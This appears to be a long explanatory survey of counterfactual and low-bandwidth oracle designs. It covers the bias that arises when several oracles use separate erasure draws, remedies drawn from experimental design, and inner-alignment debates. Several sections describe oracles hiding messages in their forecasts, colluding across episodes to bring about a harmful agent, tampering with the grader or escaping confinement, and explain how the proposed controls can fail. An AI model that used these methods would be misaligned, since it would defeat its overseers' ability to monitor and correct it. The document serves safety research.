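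Each oracle also meets the formal requirements on its own. Its erased answer has no effect on the outcome, so E(*F* | E₁, *o*₁) = E(*F* | E₁). The labels satisfy Wei Dai's condition in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, because the oracle they train does not influence them, although the other oracle does.

The only sign of trouble in the training record is that the profit varies across erased episodes. It is 6 in a tenth of them and 9.91 in the rest, whereas with one oracle it would always be 6. The average error in these episodes is zero, and real profits vary for many other reasons, so operators could easily miss the sign.

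More oracles make the problem worse. Suppose that there are three, and that the profit responds to the average of whichever answers people read. When one oracle's answer disappears, the other two also disappear only 1% of the time. The stable answer satisfies

*o* = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*)

which gives about 10.39. A fourth oracle would raise it to 10.49, almost the self-confirming value.

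### One draw for every oracle

Operators can fix this by making a single random draw that erases either all the answers or none of them. When the answers are erased, the company earns 6, so each oracle forecasts 6, however many oracles there are. People can still read 90% of the forecasts.

The stable answer depends on the probability *q* that the second answer is hidden when the first one is. With a shared draw, *q* is 1. For two oracles with the same *q*, the mixture formula gives the stable answer if *q* replaces ε. That answer is 9.52 at *q* = 0.1, 7.29 at *q* = 0.5 and 6.02 at *q* = 0.99.

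The operators could instead keep separate draws and give reward only when all of them result in erasure. This also leads to a forecast of 6, but most erasures go unused. With ε = 0.1, two oracles would get a label in 1% of episodes instead of 10%, and three would get one in 0.1%.

One entry in *Contest* uses a shared erasure to check an oracle's confidence. A second oracle predicts the first oracle's score, and the operators discard the first answer if the predicted score is too poor. For the company that earns 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4, the second oracle would predict a squared error of 3 for a forecast of 6. The erasure must be shared because the first oracle is scored only when its own answer is erased.

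A single organisation can easily share a draw among its oracles, but rival organisations may not. A commenter on an AI alignment forum describes several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. Each group erases some of its own answers, but the groups don't coordinate their draws, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other oracles' answers have influenced. The commenter fears that the oracles would eventually make manipulative predictions. In the company example, the forecasts do drift towards the self-confirming value, though no oracle chooses its forecast for its effect.

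Even a common random number isn't enough if the groups use it differently. Suppose both groups draw the same number between 0 and 1, but the first erases its answer if the number is below 0.1 and the second only if it is below 0.01. When the second group erases its answer, the first always does too, so the second group's oracle forecasts 6. But when the first group erases its answer, people still read the second group's forecast nine times out of ten, so the first group's oracle forecasts 7.62.

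A single group can also undo the arrangement by staying outside it. If its oracle uses an independent draw with ε = 0.1, everyone's stable forecast returns to 9.52. An investment firm might well prefer to stay outside, because it would be the only one with a forecast whenever the shared draw kept its rivals from reading theirs.

### Forecasts published while a question is still open

Later forecasts cause the same trouble when a question takes a long time to resolve. Suppose that different oracles forecast the company's annual profit in January, April, July and October, with a separate draw for each and ε = 0.1. People react only to the latest forecast they have read, and each oracle knows which earlier forecasts people have read. The best answers can be found by starting with October and working backwards:

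| Month of forecast | Later forecasts still to come | Best answer if people have read no forecast yet |
|---|---|---|
| October | 0 | 6 |
| July | 1 | 7.62 |
| April | 2 | 9.22 |
| January | 3 | 10.17 |

The October oracle can forecast the true unread profit because no other forecast follows it. If the draw erases January's answer, people will almost certainly read at least one of the next three, and each of those forecasts allows for the ones after it. The January oracle's forecast is therefore close to the self-confirming value, even though all four oracles answer their own questions correctly.

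A commenter on *Contest* suggests using only short-range oracles, and never using one while another oracle's prediction is still open. The commenter adds that the whole world would have to coordinate, that people would be tempted to use longer or overlapping ranges to gain an advantage, and that the safety of today's answers would depend on whether people followed the rule in future.

The commenters then arrive at a less disruptive rule, under which people stop using oracles for *N* days only after an *N*-day forecast is erased. "Erasure insurance" would compensate clients for the interruption. The commenters were worried about a hostile future AI that sends messages back through a chain of oracles, but the pause would also keep ordinary later forecasts out of the scoring window.

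The further ahead the oracle predicts, the more days the operators lose to pausing. If they ask one question a day with ε = 0.01, they publish 99 forecasts on average before an erasure. With 30-day forecasts, they then pause for 30 days, so they publish on about 76% of days. With one-year forecasts, the share falls to 21%. Lowering ε to 0.001 would raise that share to 73%, but the operators would then get only one label every 3.7 years.

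### Influence that outlasts its episode

A pause prevents later forecasts from affecting the outcome, but earlier ones may already have changed the company. For example, successful publicity could attract investment that raises profits for years.

In the simplest case, each year's profit becomes the next year's baseline *b*. The counterfactual oracle correctly forecasts *b* each year, people read the forecast, and the company earns 1.3*b*. If *b* starts at 6 and people read five forecasts in a row, the profits are 7.8, 10.14, 13.18, 17.14 and 22.28. If nobody had read them, the company would still be earning 6.

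Each of those forecasts was correct as a counterfactual. The fifth was 17.14, and if the draw had erased it, the company would have earned 17.14. The sixth is 22.28, and it would also prove correct if erased. The oracle excludes the effect of its current answer but includes the effects of earlier answers. In symbols, it reports E(*F*₆ | E₆, history), which is 22.28, whereas E(*F*₆ | E₁, …, E₆) is 6.

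Leaving earlier answers in place can be useful. In "Debate prep", another entry in *Contest*, an oracle predicts how a future debate will go, and a candidate uses the prediction to prepare. The oracle then predicts the debate again with the better-prepared candidate, and the process repeats until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure happens. Each new prediction needs to account for the preparation that earlier ones made possible.

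Operators who want to know what would have happened with no forecasts at all need a run of erased episodes. If the draws are independent, the probability that *k* episodes in a row go unread is ε^*k*. With ε = 0.1, the probability for the six years above is one in a million. In this example, the run must also begin before anyone has read a forecast, because a forecast's influence never fades. If six unread years started from a baseline of 22.28, the profit would be 22.28 in each of them.

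In practice, the influence would probably fade. Suppose only half of any profit above 6 carries over to the next year's baseline. If people read every forecast, the baseline settles at about 8.57. Once they stop reading, the company earns 8.57, 7.29, 6.64, 6.32, 6.16 and then 6.08 in successive years. Profit therefore comes within 0.1 of 6 only after six unread years in a row, and independent draws would again produce such a run only once in a million attempts.

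### Remedies from experimental design

Statisticians have long dealt with both of these problems in experiments on people and markets. When one person's treatment affects another person's result, they call it interference between units. In a vaccine trial, for example, vaccinated people can protect their unvaccinated neighbours, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. Researchers can reduce this by assigning whole villages to the vaccine or the comparison group.

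Companies face interference when they test new prices in a market where all customers compete for the same supply. A ride-hailing company might therefore run a switchback experiment, in which the whole city alternates between the old and new prices. This introduces carry-over, because drivers who moved across the city under one set of prices are still there when the prices change. Experimenters respond by lengthening the periods and ignoring the data from the start of each one.

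For the oracle, spacing means waiting between forecasts until the effect of the last one has faded. In the example where half the extra profit carries over, the operators could issue a forecast every five years. The baseline would then fall to about 6.06 before each new forecast, and an ordinary independent draw would be enough, but people would go without a forecast in four years out of five.

Readers would lose far fewer forecasts if the operators made one draw for each six-year block. They could erase all six forecasts in a tenth of the blocks and score only the last forecast in each erased block. People could still read 90% of the forecasts. Over 600 years, 60 forecasts would go unread on average, as with independent draws, but these would yield only 10 labels instead of 60.

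Blocks also give the oracle a new way to detect erasure. If it learns in the fourth year that nobody has read its forecasts since the block began, it can infer that this year's forecast is hidden too. It then has a reason to be accurate only in erased blocks. The operators could prevent this by collecting all six forecasts before making the draw, as Armstrong and O'Rourke allow for multiple questions, but the oracle would then have to make the last forecast six years ahead. A sequence predictor that always assumes erasure could use the latest information, although it would still need erased blocks to learn from.

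Joint randomisation, the equivalent of assigning whole villages, uses one shared draw for all companies whose profits affect one another. This makes the labels less informative, because companies in the same year share economic conditions. Suppose the operators forecast profits for 100 companies in each of 100 years, with ε = 0.1. Profits have a standard deviation of 2, and shared conditions account for 5% of their variation. The standard error of the average profit is then about 0.08 with separate draws. One shared draw per year roughly doubles it to 0.15, although both methods produce about 1,000 labels.

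All three remedies require the operators to know something about the influence they are trying to remove. To choose a gap or a block length, they need to know how long the influence lasts, and to decide which forecasts should share a draw, they need to know which companies it reaches. If they underestimate either, some influence remains in the labels, and they won't be able to detect it from the oracle's scores.

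### Subquestions during an erased episode

Operators might sometimes want to use an oracle while another answer is hidden. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in the discussion under *Contest*. His entry builds on iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which an AI learns to imitate a person who can consult that same AI.

After an erasure, a person answers the question without seeing the oracle's answer, but can ask the oracle subquestions. An automated system then compares the person's answer with the hidden one and rewards the oracle for similarity. The same procedure applies to every subquestion, so some of the oracle's answers to these are also erased, and a person must answer those subquestions instead.

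Wei Dai asked whether this was safe, because the person reads most of the answers to subquestions while the main question is still open. The oracle might give an answer that makes the person's final conclusion easier to predict, instead of the best answer to the subquestion. Paul Christiano replied that the oracle only maximises its reward on the current question, so it has no incentive to improve its score on the main question. If it also tried to increase its reward on other questions, he argued, asking questions one after another would be a problem too, because it could use one answer to make the next question easier.

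Some numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a precise answer to a subquestion has an expected squared error of 1, and a vague one an error of 2. If the person reads the precise answer, the oracle's error on the main question will be 4, but if the person reads the vague one, it will be only 1. An oracle rewarded separately for each question prefers the precise answer. If its reward combines both scores and ε = 0.1 for the subquestion, the relevant expected errors are

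precise answer: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7

vague answer: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

The oracle would then choose the vague answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for multiple questions adds the scores together but avoids this problem by erasing all the answers at once.

Wei Dai still saw a difference between subquestions and questions asked one after another. In a sequence, an oracle can influence which question comes next, but if each question includes the full history, this doesn't improve its score on any given question. With subquestions, one answer can directly improve the score on a main question that the oracle has already answered. Dai later acknowledged a gap in this argument, since an oracle that escaped its confinement could supply a false history. Christiano did not see why the distinction should matter much. Armstrong awarded Dai $50 for the critique, and wrote in *Results of $1,000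 Oracle contest* (2020) that it helped him understand both Christiano's approach and his own.

Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if all the subquestions' answers disappeared as well. Dai objected that people would then have to answer every subquestion themselves. If each question led to ten subquestions, three levels deep, they would have to answer 1,111 questions to score the oracle's answer to one. They would run out of resources, so the oracle would have no useful human answer to predict. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem.

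His original version needs far less human work, as long as erasures are rare enough. If each question has five subquestions and ε = 0.1, people must answer two questions on average, including the original, to score one erased answer. With ten subquestions, however, each level of subquestions adds one more question on average.

Whether the subquestions bias the result depends on what the operators want to predict. If they want to predict the profit a company would make if the prediction went unread, answers to subquestions would cause the same error as a second oracle if they reached investors. Hubinger, however, wants to predict what a person would conclude with the oracle's help, so the influence of the other answers is part of the target. This allows self-confirming answers. Another commenter points out that the oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument for repeating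 that same argument. The person would read it in reply to a subquestion and repeat it as the final answer, which would then match the oracle's hidden answer to the main question.

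## When oracles in different episodes cooperate

Separate draws bias honest oracles by accident, because people read some answers while others stay hidden. Very capable oracles could also cooperate to exploit separate draws, even if each cared only about the reward in its own episode. Armstrong and several commenters developed this argument in forum posts by reasoning about what such systems would choose, not from experiments.

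### How an unread answer could earn a reward

An erased answer stays in the scoring machine until the outcome is known. Suppose somebody builds a powerful AI agent in the meantime. The agent could change the outcome to match the erased answer, or break into the scoring machine and award the highest possible score. Suppose also that it does this only for oracles whose answers would have helped create the agent if people had read them.

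An oracle that expects such an agent can gain by giving that kind of answer. The answer has no effect in the erased episode, where the oracle collects its reward. But the oracle has to answer before the draw, so in most episodes people read the same answer, and some of them may act on it. The shutdown doesn't protect against this, because the oracle gets no reward in episodes where its answer is read.

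The agent could come from another oracle's answer. Suppose two oracles forecast the profits of two unrelated companies, with separate draws and ε = 0.1. Each company will earn 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4. Neither forecast affects the other company, so the ordinary bias from separate draws doesn't arise, and the honest forecast is 6. Let the score be 10 minus the squared error. In an erased episode, an honest forecast scores 7 on average and a perfect one scores 10.

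Each oracle could instead hide a message in its forecast. Armstrong suggests putting it in the least significant part of the answer, where it reduces accuracy only slightly. If the message moves the forecast by 0.1, the expected score falls to 6.99. Suppose anyone who reads the message builds an agent that makes the other oracle's forecast come true, provided that forecast also contains a message. A long written answer could hold the design of an AI, though a few decimal places hardly could.

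| Answers erased | Probability | What people read | Rewards if both are honest (first, second) | Rewards if both hide a message (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | Both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 9% | The second | 7, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Second only | 9% | The first | 0, 7 | 0, 10 |
| Both | 1% | Nothing | 7, 7 | 6.99, 6.99 |

Each oracle's expected reward is 0.7 with honesty and 0.97 with joint manipulation. Each oracle helps the other when its own reward is zero anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by helping. The people involved get the agent in 99% of episodes.

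### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong gives a condition for joint manipulation to beat separate honesty. Let *G* be the extra reward that an oracle gets from the deal when its own answer is erased and people read the other one. Let *C* be the reward that it loses by hiding a message when both answers are erased. If the other oracle's answer is erased with probability ε, the deal pays when (1 − ε)*G* > ε*C*, or

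*G* > *C* · ε/(1 − ε)

The gain when people read the partner's message must outweigh the loss when nobody reads anything, each weighted by how often it happens. The oracle's own erasure probability cancels out, because the oracle earns nothing unless its own answer is erased. Armstrong notes that ε/(1 − ε) is small when ε is small, so the condition will usually hold. Here *G* is 3 and *C* is 0.01, so the comparison is between 3 and about 0.001.

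With these numbers, the oracles gain from the deal if more than about 1 in 270 of the messages people read leads to the agent. Raising the erasure probability to ε = 0.5 only raises this threshold to about 1 in 150. If the message doesn't reduce accuracy, any chance of success is enough, as with leaked rewards.

The scoring rule limits what an agent can offer. If a company will certainly earn 6, the honest forecast already gets the full reward of 10, so there is nothing to gain from a deal. The rule 2*Fo* − *o*² has no such limit. An honest forecast of 6 normally gets a reward of 36 under that rule, but an agent that raised the profit to 1,000 would increase the reward for the same forecast to 11,964.

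### Who would start the trade

Whether the oracles cooperate depends on how they make decisions. The expected reward of the first oracle in the example is:

| First oracle's choice | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle hides a message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden message | 0.699 | 0.97 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what the action causes. If the two oracles answer separately, the first oracle's message can't cause the second oracle to include a message. A causal oracle that expects an honest partner therefore compares 0.699 with 0.7 and stays honest.

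*Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that an agent following functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, so it also controls what a twin running the same algorithm does. For two identical oracles, the only possible outcomes are then those in which both do the same thing, so they compare 0.7 with 0.97 and both hide a message. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a related idea superrationality. In a paper on cooperation between distant civilisations, Oesterheld describes it as cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent to make the opponent's cooperation more likely.

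The oracles can cooperate without communicating, but only under several conditions. Each must have good reason to think that the other reasons in a similar way, or know enough about its code or commitments to predict it. They must also settle on the same deal, and Armstrong notes that they could fail to do so if several were available. The reward has to come from outside the protocol, and the agent must gain control before the machine scores the hidden answer. Armstrong expects that whether superrational oracles would try this depends on their incentives, their decision theories and the operators' precautions.

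Building a causal oracle may not solve the problem, because its operators don't control everyone else's oracles. Armstrong considers a causal oracle that faces a functional one, where each knows the other's code. The functional oracle commits to hiding a message, and the causal oracle predicts this. The right-hand column of the table then applies, where a message earns 0.97 and honesty earns 0.7, so the causal oracle hides a message too, for purely causal reasons. The functional oracle doesn't have to commit first, as long as the causal oracle can predict what it will do.

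The same column shows that two causal oracles are safe only if each expects the other to be honest. If each expected a message from the other, each would do better by sending one, because the agent rewards only oracles that took part. If it rewarded honest oracles equally, an honest forecast would always earn slightly more.

A commenter describes another route to cooperation, which doesn't require two oracles to run at the same time. Suppose one kind of answer would lead to the release of every later oracle. An oracle about to give that answer might reason that earlier oracles probably thought as it does, so one of them may have already given it. Its own choice raises its estimate of the chance that somebody will free it in the moments before shutdown. The choice doesn't affect the past, but an oracle that treats its choices as evidence could still act on the estimate. With ε = 0.01 and the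 rewards used earlier for leaks, raising the estimated chance by about 1 in 990 would be enough to favor giving the answer.

### A chain of oracles through time

A later agent can also influence an oracle that reports its expectations honestly. One commenter proposed asking an oracle to predict the message its operators would write a week later if its answer were erased. The operators would promise to make the message as useful as they could to their past selves. The same commenter warned that if a harmful agent took over during that week, the agent would write the message, and an accurate oracle would pass it on to people in the present. Relying on oracles to build safe AI would increase this risk, because the prediction describes a world without the oracle's help, where a harmful agent is more likely to appear.

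This cooperation can extend into a chain. Armstrong's version starts with an oracle that predicts some quantity two days ahead. A harmful agent will appear after one day, in time to control the quantity and reward the oracle. In return, the oracle must include a message in its prediction that would lead people to build such an agent sooner. That earlier agent would fall within the two-day horizon of a second oracle, asked a day before the first, which can make the same deal. Each further oracle can make the agent appear even earlier.

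Suppose the oracles make one-year forecasts, people take a month to build an agent after reading a message, and the agent needs a month to control the outcome. Each link then brings the agent forward by up to ten months, so twelve links would be enough to bring an agent ten years away into the present.

The chain must end with a harmful agent, and in Armstrong's formulation, such an agent must eventually appear even if every oracle answers honestly. The oracles' horizons must also overlap, and each message must make an agent more likely within the horizon of the oracle before it. A message that only helps bring about an agent in the distant future earns no reward.

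The agent must also be willing to spend resources controlling the outcome in a world where the oracle's answer was erased. It gains nothing in that world, because the benefit arises only in the alternative world where people read the answer. Decision theorists call this kind of problem counterfactual mugging. Wei Dai pointed out that the agent would have to decide in favour of spending the resources, while the oracle needs only causal reasoning. An agent that cared only about the future of its own world would not spend them. Another commenter suggested that many possible agents might compete for the same oracle, and that their conflicting offers could add enough noise to give some protection.

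Armstrong first concluded that the chain could only make a harmful agent arrive sooner, not create one. A commenter then asked whether two oracles running at the same time, with independent erasures, could bring about an agent that rewarded both. Armstrong added a note that oracles able to trade in this way could produce such an agent directly. In the two-company example, no harmful agent would exist if both oracles were honest.

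### Two simulators without a goal

Another commenter argues that the same result doesn't require an oracle that seeks reward. For example, two systems might each simulate the world without themselves and print a forecast, one of share prices and the other of crop yields. If both forecasts encode the same harmful AI, then in the first system's simulation, people read the crop forecast and build the AI, which manipulates share prices until they encode it too. This makes the share price forecast correct, and the crop forecast is correct for the same reason.

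This is a self-confirming prediction across two systems, and restricting each system to its own episode or to causal reasoning wouldn't rule it out. But two ordinary forecasts could be just as consistent. The commenter doesn't describe a process that would lead the simulators to the harmful pair, so the example shows only that such a pair could be accurate.

To fix this, the commenter proposes having each system search its simulation for any process with the same logical structure as itself and blank out that process's answer too, so that each would predict a world with no such forecasts. Someone objected in reply that this works only if one system can recognise the other, which requires a model of how the other works.

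### Oracles that refuse every deal

Armstrong's main defence is an oracle that reasons in two steps. It first assumes that its algorithm gives a default answer, such as a blank page, and works out how everything else, including any copies of itself, would respond. It then treats those responses as fixed and chooses the answer that earns the most reward.

In the two-company example, the other oracle would expect a blank page and have nothing to gain from a message, so it would answer honestly. The first oracle's best response is then to answer honestly too. Armstrong calls this design an anti-functional agent because it uses functional reasoning to predict others but not to make its own choices.

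The defence can fail if the other oracle hides a message whatever happens, because the second step then compares 0.97 with 0.7 again and selects the message. Other oracles therefore have an incentive to appear certain to hide one. Armstrong's oracle would have to recognise that the other oracle gains nothing by sending a message to an oracle that answers with a blank page. It would also have to detect an earlier system that had deliberately built an oracle to always hide a message.

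The defence also leaves ordinary bias in place. Suppose that two oracles with separate draws forecast the company that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, and that ε = 0.1. The refusing oracle assumes its own page is blank, concludes that the other will forecast 6, and answers 7.62. If the other oracle can follow this reasoning, it answers 8.49 instead of 6. Armstrong accepts such misjudgements in order to reject all trades.

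The design is also hard to specify. The refusing oracle's first step requires calculating how probable an outcome would be if an algorithm gave a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the proponents of functional decision theory don't explain how to do this.

The oracle must also know which oracle it is. An oracle that doesn't know which of several copies it is, or whether it is a simulation inside another AI, could choose the policy that is best for all of them, and even a causal oracle would then behave like a functional one. Armstrong would instruct it to act as the oracle in this particular box, answering this particular question. A commenter replies that a distant AI could simulate the box and the instruction too. Armstrong responds by giving such simulated worlds a prior probability of zero. The commenter objects that this prior has to be built in from the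 start, and that operators can't add it to a trained model by mentioning it in the question.

Armstrong expects an agent that refuses all deals to design a successor that reasons differently, because refusing all deals also means losing good ones. Operators would have to keep the agent from losing this property during training or self-modification. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes blindness to both causal and non-causal influence as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and reports no known training process that makes it more likely.

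### Limits on time and shared draws

Short horizons make it harder for oracles to cooperate, whether they run simultaneously or in a chain. If each forecast covers only a few minutes, people would have to read a message, build an agent and lose control of the outcome within those minutes for cooperation to succeed. Armstrong suggests that operators could allow longer answers when horizons are shorter. But short horizons rule out questions about annual profits and most other questions that people would want to ask.

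Another option is to agree on a date that no forecast may cross. The last oracles before that date can't earn anything from an agent that appears after it, so they have no reason to help bring one about, and then neither do the oracles before them. This breaks the chain even if people use long horizons at other times. It doesn't stop two simultaneous oracles from cooperating if their forecasts both end before the date, and it doesn't protect against an agent that arises before the date for other reasons. Like short horizons, the agreement works only if everyone keeps to it.

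If a single draw decides whether people read every oracle's answer or none, the oracles gain nothing from the trade, because no oracle can earn a reward while people read another's message. The two middle rows of the payoff table no longer apply, and an oracle that hides a message earns 6.99 instead of 7.

The oracles have to share the draw almost perfectly. With the same numbers, hiding a message becomes worthwhile again if people read the partner's answer in more than about 1 in 300 of the episodes in which the oracle's own answer is erased. To break the chain, the erasure must also cover every answer published before the outcome is known, including answers from oracles that don't exist yet. Armstrong notes that somebody would have to define that whole group. *underspecification of oracle ai* concludes that only predictions about a world where oracles can't exist would prevent such interactions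 entirely, but its authors don't know how to train an oracle to make them.

Even a perfectly shared draw leaves one link of the chain intact. If a harmful agent would arise within the horizon anyway, it could still reward an erased oracle for a message that makes it arise sooner. To guard against this, Armstrong proposes giving the oracle its reward gradually, with later rewards heavily discounted, and cancelling the whole reward if people shut the oracle down during a takeover. Suppose the available reward halves every month for a year and an agent takes control after six months. The agent can then influence only 1.5% of the total reward. Raising that part from 7 to 10 would not be worth a risk of more than about 0.7% that people cancel the whole reward. This protection works only if people can shut the oracle down before the agent stops them.

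### Collusion between low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a list of permitted answers, can collude in a simpler way. It earns reward in episodes where people read its answers, so it would benefit directly from an agent that would reward it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is safe by itself, but the combined message may not be. If the operators can score the first half only after they have both, the oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message and collect their reward when people act on it.

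If the second oracle sees the first one's answer, they can cooperate through causal reasoning alone, because the first gives its half of the message expecting the second to complete it. Armstrong adds that any number of oracles could do this in sequence if the agent appears during all their episodes. If they answer simultaneously, he considers causal oracles and those that refuse deals safe, but those that use functional decision theory dangerous. Counterfactual oracles have no reason to build a message in sequence, because they get no reward when people read it.

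Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to score each answer and end its episode before asking the next question. This limits the method to problems that divide into parts that can be checked separately.

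## Whether training produces a predictor that keeps to its own episode

The arguments so far assume an oracle that aims only for reward in its current episode. A system that chooses each answer only for its effect on the current episode is called myopic. Training can't give the oracle this aim directly. It adjusts the oracle's parameters according to how well the answers score, so it can produce any system whose answers score well, whatever that system aims for. Ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective used to train it is called inner alignment.

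Michaël Trazzi raised a simple version of this worry. After the shutdown, an almost identical oracle will face a similar question, so an oracle that wanted its successors to do well would still have a reason to escape. Others replied that the operators choose the objective and can limit it to one episode. Trazzi agreed that such an oracle wouldn't want to escape, but he didn't see how shutting a system down would give it that objective. The system starts afresh in each episode, so it has no information about the shutdown to learn from.

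In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists inner alignment among several problems that the design leaves unsolved. He therefore considers Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their oracles are both safe and useful to be wrong or misleading.

### Tampering with the grader

Dai first argued that supervised training would prevent tampering because its grader, which compares answers with correct labels, can be so simple. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that even a simple grader runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. If the operators made the machine harder to hack, they would still be running a system that was looking for ways to harm them.

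Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, doesn't optimise for tampering. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss, or measured error.

In the company example, suppose the oracle forecasts a profit of 7 and the company earns 6. Under squared error, the slope of the loss is 2 × (7 − 6) = 2, so the update lowers the forecast. If the oracle alters the record to show a profit of 7, the slope is zero and the parameters stay the same, so the update neither strengthens nor corrects the tampering. Christiano accepted that a successful tamperer would no longer be updated, and added that the same would be true of a system that interfered with training in any other way.

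This reply is weaker for an oracle trained on rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms try different answers and make the better-rewarded ones more likely, however those answers earned their reward. If tampering raised the reward from −1 to 0, such an algorithm would make tampering more common. However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that an AI could raise the reward stored in its log files without changing the reward used in training. Training would then not reinforce the tampering.

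Dai concluded from this exchange that training could produce either of two models. One minimises the real distance between its answer and the label, while the other minimises the number that the grader reports. They behave identically as long as no tampering occurs, so the operators can't distinguish them by their scores. Dai then noticed that even the first model could gain by changing the label, for example by breaking out and making the company earn what the model had forecast. The operators need a model that minimises the real distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about supervised training.

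### Selection by survival

A commenter named Ofer argued that a training algorithm could use only results from the current episode and still produce a system that acts to succeed in later ones. In his example, the algorithm leaves a model unchanged after a success and randomises all its parameters after a failure. After enough episodes, the remaining model should be one that acts to succeed in every future episode, if such a model exists.

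This can be worked out for the company that earns 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4 if nobody reads the forecast. Suppose that whenever people read a forecast of 7 or more, they sign contracts that fix the next year's unread profit at exactly 6. The operators erase forecasts with ε = 0.1 and score only the erased ones. One oracle always forecasts 6 and another always forecasts 7:

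| Expected squared error | Always forecasts 6 | Always forecasts 7 |
|---|---|---|
| In a year without contracts | 3 | 4 |
| In a year with contracts | 0 | 1 |
| Average over many scored years | 3 | 1.3 |

The forecast of 6 is better in both kinds of year. The other oracle has a lower average error only because people read its forecasts 90% of the time, which makes the following year easier to predict.

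This advantage doesn't affect gradient descent, because the contracts change only the next year's error, which isn't used to calculate the slope. With or without contracts, the expected slope at a forecast of 7 is 2, so each update lowers the forecast on average. If each update is 0.05 times the slope, it removes an average of a tenth of the distance to 6.

Ofer's algorithm gives the opposite result. Suppose that a forecast succeeds if it is within 1 of the profit. The oracle that forecasts 6 succeeds in three-quarters of its scored years, so it lasts four scored years on average. The oracle that forecasts 7 fails in every year without contracts but succeeds in every year with them, so it lasts ten scored years on average. If each randomisation is equally likely to produce either oracle, the one that forecasts 7 will be in place for 10/14, or 71%, of the scored years.

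Christiano replied that Ofer's algorithm isn't really episodic, because it optimises total performance across episodes. Dai had needed to run through the algorithm to see this, and asked for a general test. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce models with a given property, such as acting to earn high rewards in later episodes. Ofer's algorithm is clearly more likely to produce models that act this way, because other models can't last long. Christiano added that most algorithms in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode.

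In November 2019, Ofer withdrew the argument as it applied to common practical algorithms and credited the researcher Abram Demski with showing him his mistake. He still thought the argument applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole models.

Evan Hubinger argued that ordinary training could also produce a far-sighted model, because such models might be simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that a far-sighted model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the model optimized only for the current episode.

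Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually teaches a system to value later steps within an episode, and relies on a strict boundary at the episode's end. If actions in one episode can affect the next, a system might naturally continue to value steps beyond that boundary. Dai pointed out that an oracle trained on labels may give only one answer per episode, so it doesn't need to learn to value later steps. Neither persuaded the other, but Dai concluded that researchers should probably try to solve inner alignment in general instead of blocking each failure separately.

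The company example supports Dai's argument only if an oracle's far-sightedness affects its scores. Gradient descent corrects an oracle that forecasts 7 every year. But if an oracle had the same long-term aim and forecast 6 until a very valuable opportunity came up, gradient descent would not correct it before then.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods lead systems to change their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

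Their first test resembles the contracts example. A learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so its best predictions are zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easier to predict.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
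|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step, but it lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues wanted agents to care only about the current reward, so an agent passed the test if it defected.

Learners given ordinary gradient-based training almost always passed both tests. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Adding it, with large populations and short intervals between replacements, often made the learners fail, although each learner's own updates still accounted for only the current step.

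Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. Selection can favour learners that do well over several steps. It can also favour cooperation because cooperation correlates with reward, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is therefore earning a higher reward. To test the first explanation, they used a different outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

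For the second explanation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, and set it to value only the current reward. The agents usually repeated their last action. If an agent repeats each action more than three-quarters of the time, cooperation has the higher average reward, even though switching to defection would always give a higher immediate reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when each agent began in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting condition, every agent learned to defect.

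Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a population of ten. All the Q-learning agents passed.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where showing people articles changed their interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the articles' effects on users into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can strengthen those effects but not how strong they are in real services.

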